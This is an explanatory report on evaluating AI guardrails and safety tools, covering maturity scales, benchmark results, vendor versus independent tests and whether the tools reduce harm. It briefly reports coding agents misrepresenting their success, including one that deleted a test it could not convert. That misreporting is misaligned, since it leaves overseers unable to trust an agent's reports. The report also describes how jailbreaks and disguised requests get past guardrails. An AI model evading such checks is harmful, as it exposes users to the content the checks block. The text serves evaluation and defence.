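Rubinlake, whose figures run to the end of September 2026, still puts the toolkit in Trial. It cites 446,000 downloads in 30 days and about 7,200 stars as signs of adoption, and it advises teams to test whether attackers can get around the guardrail instead of relying on successful demonstrations. The two consultancies both use the word "Trial", but on their own scales, and a vendor could truthfully quote whichever ring looked better.

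### Rating the organisation

The most influential model for organisations is the Capability Maturity Model, which the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University developed to help the US Department of Defense judge software contractors. In its successor, CMMI, a company at level 1 improvises. At level 2 it manages each project, and at level 3 it has standard processes for the whole organisation. At level 4 it uses measurements to control those processes, and at level 5 it keeps improving them. A team led by a certified appraiser gives the formal rating, which lasts three years.

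OWASP's Software Assurance Maturity Model (SAMM) does something similar for security. A company can score itself from 0 to 3 on each of 15 practices, such as threat assessment and security testing. OWASP SAMM's *Navigating the AI Frontier* (2026) acknowledges that AI brings risks beyond ordinary flaws in code, including algorithmic bias, and makes the quality and integrity of training data critical.

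OWASP adapted SAMM to produce the AI Maturity Assessment (AIMA), according to the security company Tripwire. Cyber Compliance Watch lists its eight domains: responsible AI, governance, data management, privacy, design, implementation, verification and operations. Each domain has three levels, from improvised practices to continuous, optimised ones. Centraleyes' *OWASP AIMA* describes it as a self-assessment that a company carries out with a spreadsheet, without receiving a certificate.

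The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model* sorts a company's security programme into twelve categories with five levels each. The Alliance says the model isn't "a measurement of any single AI project". Vendors' brochures should include the same warning, because a company with excellent processes can release a guardrail it has hardly tested in Polish, and a careless start-up may have the best classifier on the market.

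The shop may find these models more useful for checking itself. By asking who reads the guardrail's flags, for example, it could discover that nobody does. The table compares the main scales.

| Scale | What it rates | Who decides | Main evidence | Measured efficacy or reduced harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA levels 1–9 | A technology in a given environment | Engineers and reviewers | Tests that match predictions, then results from real use | Efficacy, with no minimum; not reduced harm |
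| Levels 0–9 from Lavin and colleagues | A machine learning system or component | Review panels, mostly inside the organisation | Tests on real data, then monitoring | Efficacy, against the team's own requirements; not reduced harm |
| CNCF stages | An open-source project | A committee, by vote | Stability, security, interviews with adopters | Neither |
| OWASP project levels | OWASP's own projects | OWASP | Reliability, polish, documentation | Neither |
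| Thoughtworks radar | A tool or technique | A board of technologists | Experience and opinion | Neither |
| CMMI | A company's processes | Certified appraisers | Records and interviews | Neither, for any particular product |
| SAMM and AIMA | A company's security or AI practices | Usually the company | Answers to a questionnaire | Neither, for any particular product |

### Do higher levels go with better results?

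The best evidence that levels predict anything comes from ordinary software. In 2000, Donald Harter, Mayuram Krishnan and Sandra Slaughter published a study of 30 products that a large IT firm had developed. Products made at higher levels of the Capability Maturity Model were of better quality. The higher levels took extra work, but having fewer defects to fix saved the firm more work than they added.

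Harter and Slaughter returned to the subject with Chris Kemerer in 2012, using records of 7,545 defects from projects at a major software firm. They wanted to know whether better processes prevent serious defects or only the easy ones. Serious defects were less likely at higher maturity levels, especially in large or complex systems. The benefit was smaller when requirements were ambiguous or incomplete.

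That last result is a bad sign for guardrails, because "block harmful messages" is a very ambiguous requirement. Two employees at the shop may disagree about whether a sarcastic complaint counts as abuse, and a disciplined process won't settle the disagreement unless somebody first writes down what abuse means. Each study also used data from a single firm, which may have improved in other ways as its maturity level rose.

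NASA's scale also has some value for predicting costs. In 2006 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, compared weapons programmes by how mature their technologies were at the start of development. Programmes with mature technologies exceeded their first full estimate of research and development costs by about 5% on average, compared with about 35% for those with immature ones. Managers who start with unproven technology may also be too optimistic about other things, so the technology may not explain the whole gap. Still, a buyer could reasonably treat a low level as a warning of delays and extra costs.

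For open-source projects, the nearest equivalent is the link between OpenSSF Scorecard results and known vulnerabilities. That link was modest, and it exists partly because the score itself counts known vulnerabilities.

Fewer defects and smaller overruns do not necessarily mean less harm to customers. The organisational models for AI have had almost no time to build a record on harm. Cycode's *5 AI Security Maturity Models Compared (2026)* (2026) lists five from independent bodies. The oldest, AIMA, came out in August 2025, and the others came out in May and June 2026.

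Testing these ratings will be hard even with more time. Suppose 10% of low-rated companies and 5% of high-rated ones have a serious incident with an AI system each year. Researchers would need about 430 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference within a year. They would also have to find the incidents. If a careless company leaks ten addresses and notices two, while a careful one leaks five and notices all five, the careful company will look worse in a comparison of reported leaks.

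### What levels reward

Most maturity levels for organisations reward having a process. A guardrail maker can run the same thorough test before every release, file the results and have senior staff review them while the guardrail's detection rate stays at 50%. An appraiser would have good reason to rate the company's testing highly. This process makes improvement easier because the company knows the detection rate, but a customer who sees only the maturity level does not.

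People who assess their own company are tempted to score generously, because they often run the practices they are scoring and may want to show their managers progress. Even honest scores can make a company look more mature than it is if it combines them badly. Suppose the shop gives itself the top level, 3, in seven of AIMA's domains and 1 in verification, because it has never tested its guardrail. Its average would be 2.75, close to the maximum, but its overall level would be 1 if it took the lowest score, as Lavin and colleagues do for systems.

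Ratings also go out of date. A CMMI rating lasts three years, which may suit a company's habits, but NeMo Guardrails went from Assess to Adopt in 19 months. Even a radar published every six months can miss a lot. Thoughtworks listed LiteLLM in Trial in April 2026, a few weeks after attackers had published poisoned versions of it. Attackers did so again that October, before the next edition came out, so a team that checked the radar late that month would have read an opinion formed in the spring. A radar rating isn't meant to be a security alert, though, and many teams had good reasons to keep using LiteLLM.

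Thoughtworks acknowledges this difficulty. While preparing the April edition, its board came across several tools that were less than a month old, many built by one person with a coding agent. If the board waits for such tools to mature, its advice may be out of date when it appears, but if it moves quickly, it may recommend something that soon disappears. It is also unclear whether someone who built a tool in a weekend will still be maintaining it next year.

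### A common language

NASA makes a modest claim for its scale. It quotes Tony Strazisar, a senior technologist there, who called the scale a "commonly understood method" for explaining to collaborators how mature a technology is. Lavin and colleagues likewise present their levels as a "lingua franca" for teams with different backgrounds. A scale can be useful in this way even if it predicts nothing, because people have to be specific when they use it.

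An engineer at the shop might tell a meeting that the guardrail "works", meaning that it answered correctly in a trial on sample messages. The compliance officer might think that somebody has tested it on the shop's customers. If the engineer has to say "level 4" instead, everyone can see that several levels remain. Lavin and colleagues find that machine learning teams often skip the stages between a promising model and deployment. A manager who has the list of levels can ask about a skipped stage, such as level 7.

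Maturity levels are useful only if people mean the same thing by them, and with AI they often don't. Cycode says that companies constantly confuse the new maturity models with one another in presentations to their boards. Centraleyes says that AIMA has five domains, whereas Tripwire and Cyber Compliance Watch count eight. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that OWASP released another model in June 2026, for companies that use AI agents. A vendor that claims "level 3 AI maturity" could be referring to any of several models, some with three levels and others with five.

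The shop can ask the vendor which scale the level is on, who assigned it, for which version and environment, and when. It should also ask for the evidence behind the level. If the vendor sends the test report that supports its claim to level 8, the engineers can look up the detection rate themselves, and the level hardly matters. If the vendor has only the number, they should give it no more weight than a customer's logo on a web page.

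## How well do the tools perform when outsiders test them?

Thoughtworks placed NeMo Guardrails in the top ring of its radar, but the radar's entries give no detection rates. Several groups outside NVIDIA have tested the toolkit, with widely different results. In one study it was the best of five marketed guardrails, though no better than asking a general language model whether a message was harmful. In another, it ran at its default settings and marked every prompt as malicious. Both results could be right, because the toolkit's behaviour depends on the model and rules it runs with, and the two studies used different prompts. The online shop's engineers need to know how testers produce such scores in order to interpret them.

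### How a guardrail benchmark works

A guardrail benchmark is a set of messages labelled as harmful or harmless. Testers send each message to the guardrail and compare its output with the label. The detection rate is the share of harmful messages the guardrail flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Good benchmarks also record how long each check takes and what it costs.

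In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) describe a test of how well safety tools judge users' messages. It has 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of 11 categories such as privacy and self-harm, and 300 harmless ones. The researchers wrote 300 of the harmful requests by hand, generated 380 with a language model and took the rest from existing datasets. Two of the researchers approved every item, and the team left out borderline cases. Leaving these out makes the labels more reliable but the test easier than real use, where a shop gets plenty of borderline messages like "Replace this kettle or I'm coming down there myself."

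A guardrail's test score depends on how accurately the test prompts were labelled. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) labelled nearly 2,000 English and Chinese prompts mainly by a majority vote of three language models. If two of the three mislabel a prompt, a guardrail that judges it correctly is marked wrong.

Several guardrails in BELLS-O flagged none of the 300 harmless items, but with a sample that small, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 1.3%. For the shop, that would mean about 13,000 wrongly blocked messages a month.

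Many guardrails return a score, and the tester has to choose a threshold above which a message counts as flagged. With made-up figures, the shop's candidate might look like this:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Harmful messages missed per month | Harmless messages blocked per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 96% | 4% | 40 | 39,960 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 1% | 100 | 9,990 |
| 0.8 | 75% | 0.2% | 250 | 1,998 |

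A benchmark usually reports only one of these rows, so a guardrail can look worse than a rival just because the testers used a threshold that didn't suit it. Users make the same mistake. Saha (2026), in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, has noticed people leaving the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it works for their task. (Decision models are fast, cheap classifiers that several companies have launched recently.)

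A guardrail that detects well can still be too slow or expensive to use. In BELLS-O, Alibaba's guardrail Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B took 0.13 seconds to check a reply and cost about $0.09 per thousand replies. OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 took 1.12 seconds and cost $0.95. For a million replies a month, the shop would pay about $86 or $950. Reasoning can take much longer. In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* (Kumar, Birur and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about eight seconds when asked to reason step by step before giving a verdict, which is too long for a customer who wants to know where a parcel is.

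People also score guardrails on HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two benchmarks built to test whether a language model complies with harmful requests. Waibl and colleagues object because attackers often tailor such prompts to one model, so a guardrail's score partly depends on which model they targeted.

### General models against specialised guardrails

In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) used a benchmark called BELLS to compare five guardrails on the market with six general language models, which they simply asked whether a message was harmful. The test included 990 plain prompts and more than 5,000 jailbreaks, which are requests reworded or reformatted to get past a model's safeguards.

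All six general models scored higher overall than all five guardrails. GPT-4 scored highest at 0.926, and Mistral Large was sixth at 0.825. NeMo, the best guardrail, scored 0.820. The gap between them is far smaller than the margin of error, and the tested version of NeMo relied on a general model, GPT-3.5. The other four guardrails scored between 0.646 and 0.810. The paper's title refers to the "bitter lesson" of AI research, that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones.

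LLM Guard caught none of the plain harmful requests in nine of the 11 categories, although it flagged about 80% of the disguised ones. (The paper's summary table swaps these two results, which doesn't fit its own breakdown by category.) LLM Guard and another of the five, Prompt Guard, specialise in spotting attempts to get around a model's safeguards, so the comparison was rather harsh on them. But it was fair from the point of view of a buyer who might install one of them and expect it to catch a plain threat.

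Mariaccia and colleagues also found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of such requests, and Mistral Large answered more than half. The shop might therefore benefit from asking its assistant's own model whether a request is harmful before letting it answer.

Mariaccia is also an author of BELLS-O, which tested 33 systems from 17 developers and ran specialised guardrails only on the jobs their makers built them for. On content moderation, which covers plain harmful messages and replies, general models no longer outperformed specialised guardrails. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B came first on users' messages with a detection rate of 94.9%, but its lead over two general models, gpt-oss-120b (93.5%) and Ministral 3B (92.9%), was not statistically significant. On replies, the top five systems scored between 94.3% and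 96.1%, again with no significant difference between the specialised and the general ones. The typical specialised guardrail was about five times faster.

The ranking changed for disguised requests. The table shows detection and false-positive rates for some of the systems. The figures for disguised requests are averages over several datasets.

| System | Type | Harmful replies: detected | Harmless replies: flagged | Disguised harmful requests: detected | Disguised harmless requests: flagged |
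|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Specialised | 95.8% | 0.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 88.2% | 14.7% |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 93.9% | 14.0% | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 74.4% | 29.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | General | 92.1% | 0.0% | 60.5% | 7.8% |
| PIGuard | Specialised | not tested | not tested | 72.7% | 58.5% |

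Lakera Guard has the highest detection rate for disguised requests, but it achieves this by flagging nearly everything in disguise, including harmless questions. Waibl and colleagues count those harmless questions as errors when flagged, because they want to measure whether a guardrail recognises harm. The shop might not mind them, since customers have no good reason to disguise a question about a kettle and it could block all disguised messages and lose very little. It would be more worried that Lakera Guard flagged 14% of ordinary harmless replies at its default setting. At that rate, the shop would wrongly block about 140,000 replies a month.

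Newer or larger general models mostly had fewer false positives without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of disguised harmless requests, compared with 25.6% for Sonnet 4.5, but their detection rates were almost the same. Seventeen of the 19 systems caught fewer than half of the requests that used one particular kind of disguise.

Specialised tools did best at spotting prompt injection, which is text that tries to override an assistant's instructions. PIGuard caught 92.1% of injections with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. The general models were at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers asked them to look for harm, and an injected instruction may be harmless in itself.

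So the first study's conclusion was too broad, as Mariaccia and colleagues had warned it might be. Its five guardrails didn't include the best ones in the later test, and Qwen3Guard came out after the study. But a specialised guardrail still doesn't guarantee good detection. Google's ShieldGemma-2B caught only 18% of harmful replies. Meta's Llama Guard 4 caught 70.4% of harmful messages from users, and in the 2025 study it had also done worse than the general models.

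An overall rate can also hide the failure a team cares about most. The shop worries about people trying to get somebody else's address. OpenAI's moderation service caught 74.1% of harmful messages overall but only 46.2% of those in the privacy category, which covers stalking and the disclosure of personal data. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 93% of the privacy messages. With only 100 requests per category, each privacy figure could be off by up to ten points, but the gap between them is far larger.

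Waibl and colleagues' results have changed between versions of their paper. In the abstract of the conference version, they reported on 28 systems and described specialised guardrails as about ten times cheaper for content moderation. In the latest version, they conclude that cost depends more on how a team runs a model than on what kind of model it is. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B cost twice as much per message as gpt-oss-120b when run one message at a time, but far less when it processed many at once.

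### Contamination, overfitting and new prompts

A guardrail can score well on a benchmark because its developers trained it on the same prompts. This is called contamination, and it makes a test about as informative as an exam whose questions the students have already seen. A related problem is overfitting, in which a model learns features peculiar to its training examples. For example, it might learn that harmful requests are short and blunt. It can then do well on new prompts that resemble its training examples but fail on harmful requests that are long and polite.

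In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guardrail models on 1,445 prompts, of which 1,300 came from public datasets and 145 were new. Many of the new prompts presented a harmful request as ordinary business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the best model overall, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The accuracy of IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

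These drops are hard to compare because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones were. A guardrail that let everything through would score 38% on the public set and 7% on the new one, a drop of 31 points, even though it detected nothing in either set.

Detection rates are a fairer comparison. Young doesn't report them separately for the two sets, but we can estimate them from the published totals if we assume that each guardrail did as well on the ten new harmless prompts as on harmless prompts in general.

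| Guardrail | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Estimated detection rate, public | Estimated detection rate, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

The three best guardrails got much worse on the new prompts. Llama Guard 3-8B lost 26 points of accuracy, but its detection rate hardly changed. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B still caught about half of the harmful prompts, and it wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless ones. It did better than Qwen3Guard-8B on the new prompts, and Young suggests it may be the better choice where a team expects new kinds of attack. However, its error rates would make the shop's assistant almost unusable.

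The new set is small, and Young gives it a margin of error of 8.2 points either way. That is too little to explain a drop of 57 points but enough to make the order of the middle-ranking models uncertain. Young also wrote prompts in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and some of the labels are debatable. One example is a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering (manipulating people into giving up information), and a guardrail may be right to let it through.

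Young acknowledges that the drop doesn't prove contamination, and BELLS-O offers some evidence against it as the main cause. Of its 1,100 harmful requests, 680 did not come from existing datasets. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, the same model that Young tested, missed only about 56 requests in total. Even if all 56 were among those 680, it caught at least 91% of them. Prompts that are merely new don't seem to give it much trouble, but harmful requests that sound like routine work apparently do. (The two studies may also have used it differently. BELLS-O counted its middle verdict, "controversial", as harmful, while Young mentions only "safe" and "unsafe".)

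This is worse for the shop than contamination would be. People who want another customer's address are likely to pose as a courier or a worried relative, and their messages may look more like Young's new prompts than like the blunt requests in most public datasets.

Waibl and colleagues found another way a score can be inflated. In their first run, the small general model Ministral 3B won by a wide margin with about 97%. This made them suspicious because a related Mistral model had written the generated prompts. When they had a different model paraphrase those prompts and repeated the test, Ministral's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Apparently the related model's writing style had helped Ministral. A vendor that tests a guardrail on prompts written by its own model could unintentionally inflate the score in the same way.

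Young also found a failure that detection rates don't capture. Granite Guardian 3.2-5B wrote the harmful content instead of giving a verdict in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. Young counted these cases with an automatic check and confirmed only a sample by hand. A customer would see such text only if the shop's software passed it on. But the software would still have no verdict, so the engineers should decide beforehand whether it then blocks the message or lets it through.

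The instructions that testers give a guardrail can matter as much as the choice of guardrail. Young tried seven sets of instructions with five of the models. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy varied by one percentage point, but ShieldGemma-2B's ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%.

### Independent tests and vendors' tests

Independent testers agree on some guardrails. Qwen3Guard-8B came first on users' messages in BELLS-O and first overall in Young's study. In *TRACE*, by Wu and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology and the oil company Aramco, it was among the best on prompts, with an F1 score of 88.4. Another open guardrail, PolyGuard-8B, came first on prompts with 91.2. Llama Guard 4, which had done badly in both BELLS studies, scored only 66.5 in *TRACE*.

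They also tested guardrails on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Most did worse on this text, and PolyGuard-8B fell to 82.6. This may not matter to a shop that shows customers only the final answer, but one that displays the assistant's reasoning should check the reasoning too.

Testers disagree much more about Granite Guardian 3.2-5B. It came third on GuardBench, a 40-dataset benchmark from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, according to IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*. Young ranked it seventh of ten. This may be partly because Young counted a response without a clear verdict as an error. GuardBench also consists mostly of already public datasets, on which overfitted guardrails do best.

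IBM's models took six of the top ten places on GuardBench, but a rank also depends on who else took part. Mariaccia and colleagues describe the entrants as mainly versions of IBM's Granite and Meta's Llama Guard, with a few others. NVIDIA and Meta were the only other companies in the top ten. A company that enters many similar models in a small field can fill much of a leaderboard.

Vendors also run their own comparisons. Guardrails AI, which makes guardrails, compared more than 20 of them in six areas, such as jailbreaks and personal data, in *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025). It named itself "a top performer across multiple benchmarks". Waibl and colleagues point out that the company's own products top most of the categories.

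Two months later, Kuamr and colleagues at Enkrypt AI, a rival vendor, published a very different result. On five sets of attacks, Guardrails AI's product had F1 scores between 0.60 and 0.82, while Enkrypt's own service scored between 0.84 and 1.00. Enkrypt's staff had built three of those sets, including a collection of very long prompts on which its service scored 1.00 and the next best system scored 0.84. On the two sets that outsiders had built, Enkrypt's service was good but not the best.

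Neither company has to have cheated, because a vendor tests for the problems it has worked on and knows how to set up its own product better than its rivals' products. Both published results in which some rivals did well, and Guardrails AI says in *The Most Comprehensive AI Guardrails Benchmark Is Here* that it has released its data and code, so buyers can repeat the test. But a team that read only one of the two comparisons would think the ranking was more firmly established than it is.

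A third test of the same product had yet another result. For its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*, the consultancy Wavestone tested several guardrails at their default settings on a mix of malicious and legitimate prompts. Guardrails AI and NeMo Guardrails marked every prompt as malicious, while LLM Guard marked none. One third of the prompts were malicious, so a tool that flags everything would get an F1 score of 0.50 even though it can't tell malicious prompts from legitimate ones.

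Failures like these may come from the tool's settings, since hardly anyone would keep using a filter that blocks every customer. But if the shop plans to use the default settings, it should take test results from those settings seriously.

The guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google did best in Wavestone's test, all with F1 scores above 0.80, and Microsoft's never flagged a legitimate prompt. But the same Microsoft service scored 0.01 on one of Enkrypt's attack sets, and one of its functions caught 52.9% of harmful messages in a single BELLS-O run. A vendor and a competitor could therefore quote accurate results that give opposite impressions of the same service.

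| Comparison | Who ran it | Does the tester sell guardrails? | What came out on top |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Guardrails Index | Guardrails AI | Yes | Its own products, in most categories |
| *No Free Lunch With Guardrails* | Enkrypt AI | Yes | No single winner; its own service was among the best |
| GuardBench | European Commission researchers | No | IBM's Granite Guardian models |
| Wavestone's test | A consultancy | No, but it advises companies that buy them | The three cloud providers' guardrails |
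| Young's study | A researcher at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas | No | Qwen3Guard-8B overall, but not on new prompts |
| *TRACE* | A university and an oil company | No | PolyGuard-8B on prompts |
| BELLS-O | Researchers in Austria and France | No | Qwen3Guard-8B on users' messages; different systems on other tasks |

In both vendors' comparisons, the vendor's own product did well. The independent tests don't agree on a winner either, but none of the testers had a product to promote. I would trust a guardrail that does well in several independent tests more than one that wins a single test by a wide margin.

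All these comparisons date quickly. Neither BELLS-O nor *TRACE* ranks decision models such as TypeSafe's Jev. In *Benchmarking AI decision models against traditional guardrails*, Cyril (2026) describes how Red Hat staff compared Jev with guardrails that Red Hat itself offers. Buyers who want an independent result for the newest products will often have to wait for one or run a test themselves. None of the benchmarks records what happens to customers, so even an excellent score doesn't show how much harm a guardrail prevents.

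### Are popular guardrails better?

To find out whether guardrails that score better are also downloaded more, somebody would have to record the downloads of every guardrail in a benchmark on the same day and compare the two rankings. There doesn't seem to be a published list of this kind. IBM Research reports nearly 36,000 downloads for its three best models on GuardBench. PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B* gives 3.1 million downloads for the smallest version of Qwen3Guard. Neither page dates its count, so the counts don't show that the Qwen model is almost a hundred times as popular.

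The small Qwen model has 3.1 million downloads but only 73 likes, or about one like for every 42,000 downloads. An engineer who sorted guardrails by downloads would find it near the top, but might never notice it when sorting by likes. It also performed well in BELLS-O, where it caught 92.8% of harmful replies, three points fewer than the version with 8 billion parameters, in less than half the time. The downloads may come from teams that chose it for its detection rate and speed, or from automated systems that download it repeatedly.

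NeMo Guardrails is widely downloaded and has Thoughtworks' top rating, but its results in outside tests were mixed. At its default settings, it could not distinguish malicious prompts from legitimate ones in Wavestone's test, but it was one of the better systems in Enkrypt's test when it ran with a good model. Download counts don't distinguish between these two setups.

These cases are too few to establish whether popular guardrails are better on average.

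### Test tools

All the benchmarks above test guardrails, and vulnerability scanners such as garak need a different kind of test. Researchers could plant known flaws in an assistant and count how many each scanner finds. They would also need people to read a sample of the assistant's responses and check whether the scanner's automatic grader judged them correctly.

Small grading errors can make most of the failures in a report false. Suppose a scanner collects 840 responses, of which 20 are real failures. If its grader misses 20% of the real failures and wrongly marks 5% of the good responses as failures, it will report 16 real failures and 41 false ones. Engineers working from that report would spend most of their time on problems that don't exist, and the report would omit four real ones. Another scanner with equally good prompts and a stricter grader could report three times as many failures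 for the same assistant.

Wavestone's test shows another limit of such tools, which is that a test made up only of attacks can't measure how often a guardrail blocks harmless prompts. After its first comparison, the consultancy used Promptfoo to attack the guardrails from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Each blocked between 95% and 97% of the attacks, so the results hardly differed, although the first test had found that Amazon's blocked the most malicious prompts and Microsoft's had the fewest false positives. At higher sensitivity settings, the two adjustable guardrails caught more attacks but also blocked more harmless prompts. A guardrail that blocked every message, as NeMo Guardrails did at its defaults, would get a perfect score on an attack-only test.

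## Is there evidence that safety tools reduce harm in use?

Few published evaluations of AI safety tools measure whether using them reduces harm to people. The online shop can use benchmarks to find out how many labelled messages a guardrail catches, but not how many customers it protects.

### From flags to harm avoided

Suppose the shop tries a guardrail with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. (These figures are made up, like the others for the shop.) Out of a million messages a month, 1,000 are harmful:

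| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| All messages | 20,930 | 979,070 | 1,000,000 |

Only 4.5% of the messages this guardrail flags are harmful. The shop's earlier candidate caught 90% of harmful messages and flagged 1% of harmless ones. Compared with that candidate, this guardrail catches 50 more harmful messages and flags 9,990 more harmless ones, or about 200 extra false alarms for each extra catch.

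The share of flags that are right depends on the base rate, the share of messages that are harmful. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) found that coding agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions, a much higher base rate. One agent, for example, reported that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one it couldn't convert. In a million such sessions, a monitor with the same error rates as the shop's guardrail would correctly flag 19,000 and wrongly flag 19,600, so about half of its flags would be right.

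The guardrail's 950 correct flags prevent fewer than 950 harms, because the assistant would have refused many of those requests anyway. If the assistant refuses 800 of the 1,000 harmful messages, only 200 can lead to a bad reply. The guardrail may also do worse on those 200, because wording that gets past the assistant may get past the guardrail. If all 50 of the messages it misses are among those 200, the guardrail prevents 150 bad replies a month. All 150 might only have been rude, which matters far less than disclosing a customer's address.

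People who want an address may also try again after a block. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past the guardrail, someone who makes 14 attempts has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. But the attempts aren't independent, because an attacker may learn from each block which words to avoid, or the guardrail may block every version of the same request. Either way, the shop can't use the share of messages caught to work out how many attackers it stops. An attacker who is blocked 13 times and then gets the address adds 13 catches to the guardrail's record.

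If the shop sets the guardrail to flag messages without blocking them, it needs people to read the flags. At 30 seconds each, 20,930 flags take 174 hours a month, which is more than one full-time job. Fewer than eight of those hours are spent on harmful messages. Employees who find one real case in every 22 flags may start to skim or skip them. If they read only every fifth flag, they will see about 190 of the 950 harmful messages.

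Finally, the shop may take more risks because it has a guardrail. Suppose a bad reply costs $5 on average, so 200 a month cost $1,000. The guardrail prevents 150 of them, which cuts the monthly cost to $250. The manager then lets the assistant issue refunds without a person's approval, and the average cost of a bad reply rises to $25. The remaining 50 now cost $1,250 a month, more than the 200 cost without the guardrail.

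### How people evaluate responsible AI toolkits

Berman, Goyal and Madaio (2024), in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools*, examined how people test responsible AI toolkits. At the end of 2022 they compiled a list of 243 tools and removed those that were unavailable, too abstract or not really tools, which left 145. They chose 27 of these, of different kinds, and read 37 publications that discuss evaluations of them. The 27 included ten software toolkits, six documentation templates and similar transparency aids, and five workshop guides.

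Most of the evaluations tested usability. Nine publications used workshops, the most common activity, and seven used worked examples. Others relied on interviews, surveys or watching people think aloud as they used a tool. None of the ten kinds of activity Berman and colleagues list is a trial comparing teams that use a tool with teams that don't.

Only four of the 37 publications directly discussed effectiveness, and only two of those studied it. Both tested workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops, and both called what they measured "initial effectiveness". Of the other two, one asserted that its guide was effective, and the other noted that usability measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

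The researchers tried to pick widely adopted tools, but they found no evidence of use for seven of the 27. They accepted even weak evidence, such as more than 20 academic citations or more than 40 copies of the project on GitHub, neither of which proves that a development team has used a tool. Companies may still use the seven tools without publishing anything about it.

Usability tests can miss a tool's effect because they usually study one person at a time. A participant might easily complete a fairness check in an hour-long session but then fail to persuade a manager to act on the result. Many evaluations also used the same few public datasets, such as the 1994 US census, and recruited computer science students or the evaluators' colleagues. Ease of use can do harm if it leads people to trust a tool too much. In one evaluation, almost half of the participants who relied on the tool alone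 could not correctly interpret what a model had done.

To connect a tool with its intended effect, Berman and colleagues recommend writing down a "theory of change", a list of the steps by which using the tool should bring about the outcome. For the shop's impact assessment template, the list might be:

1. An employee notices that customers with weak English may get worse answers, and records it.
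2. Somebody with authority reads the assessment.
3. That person orders a change to the assistant.
4. The change gives those customers better answers.

A usability test covers only the first step. If each of the four steps succeeds 70% of the time once the previous one has, the template helps customers in about 24% of cases. Listing the steps also helps an evaluator see where to look for other causes. For example, a strict manager might have ordered the change even without the template.

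The 27 tools are a varied but unrepresentative sample, so the proportion of evaluations that study effectiveness, two in 37, may not hold for all such tools. The search also predates most of today's guardrails. Companies may have done better evaluations that they never published, but a team choosing a toolkit can't use those.

### Faulty measures

A tool can also fail because it measures the wrong thing. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023) reviewed 18 AI governance tools for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group. Most of the tools came from governments and intergovernmental organisations, and many are guidance documents and questionnaires. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported that 38% of the tools included "faulty fixes", which does not mean that 38% of them don't work.

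Kaye and Dixon counted a tool if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised: SHAP, LIME and the four-fifths rule. SHAP and LIME estimate how much each input contributed to a model's decision, such as how far a low income counted against a loan applicant. The four-fifths rule comes from US employment law and is used to check for discrimination in hiring. If a company hires 50% of male applicants and 35% of female ones, the ratio is 70%, below the rule's 80% threshold. Kaye and Dixon object to using this threshold for AI systems unrelated to hiring.

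Seven of the 18 tools met the criterion, for quite different reasons:

| Published by | Why it counted |
|---|---|
| Chile's procurement agency | Standard contract terms mention LIME as a possible way to explain decisions |
| India's NITI Aayog, a government body | A document on principles briefly mentions SHAP and LIME |
| US Government Accountability Office | A framework mentions the toolkit AI Fairness 360 as an example of guidance |
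| Inter-American Development Bank | A handbook includes the method behind SHAP in a detailed workbook |
| Monetary Authority of Singapore | Documents mention the four-fifths rule, two fairness toolkits, SHAP and LIME |
| Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority | The testing software AI Verify runs SHAP |
| OECD | A catalogue has 15 entries that use or contain the criticised methods |

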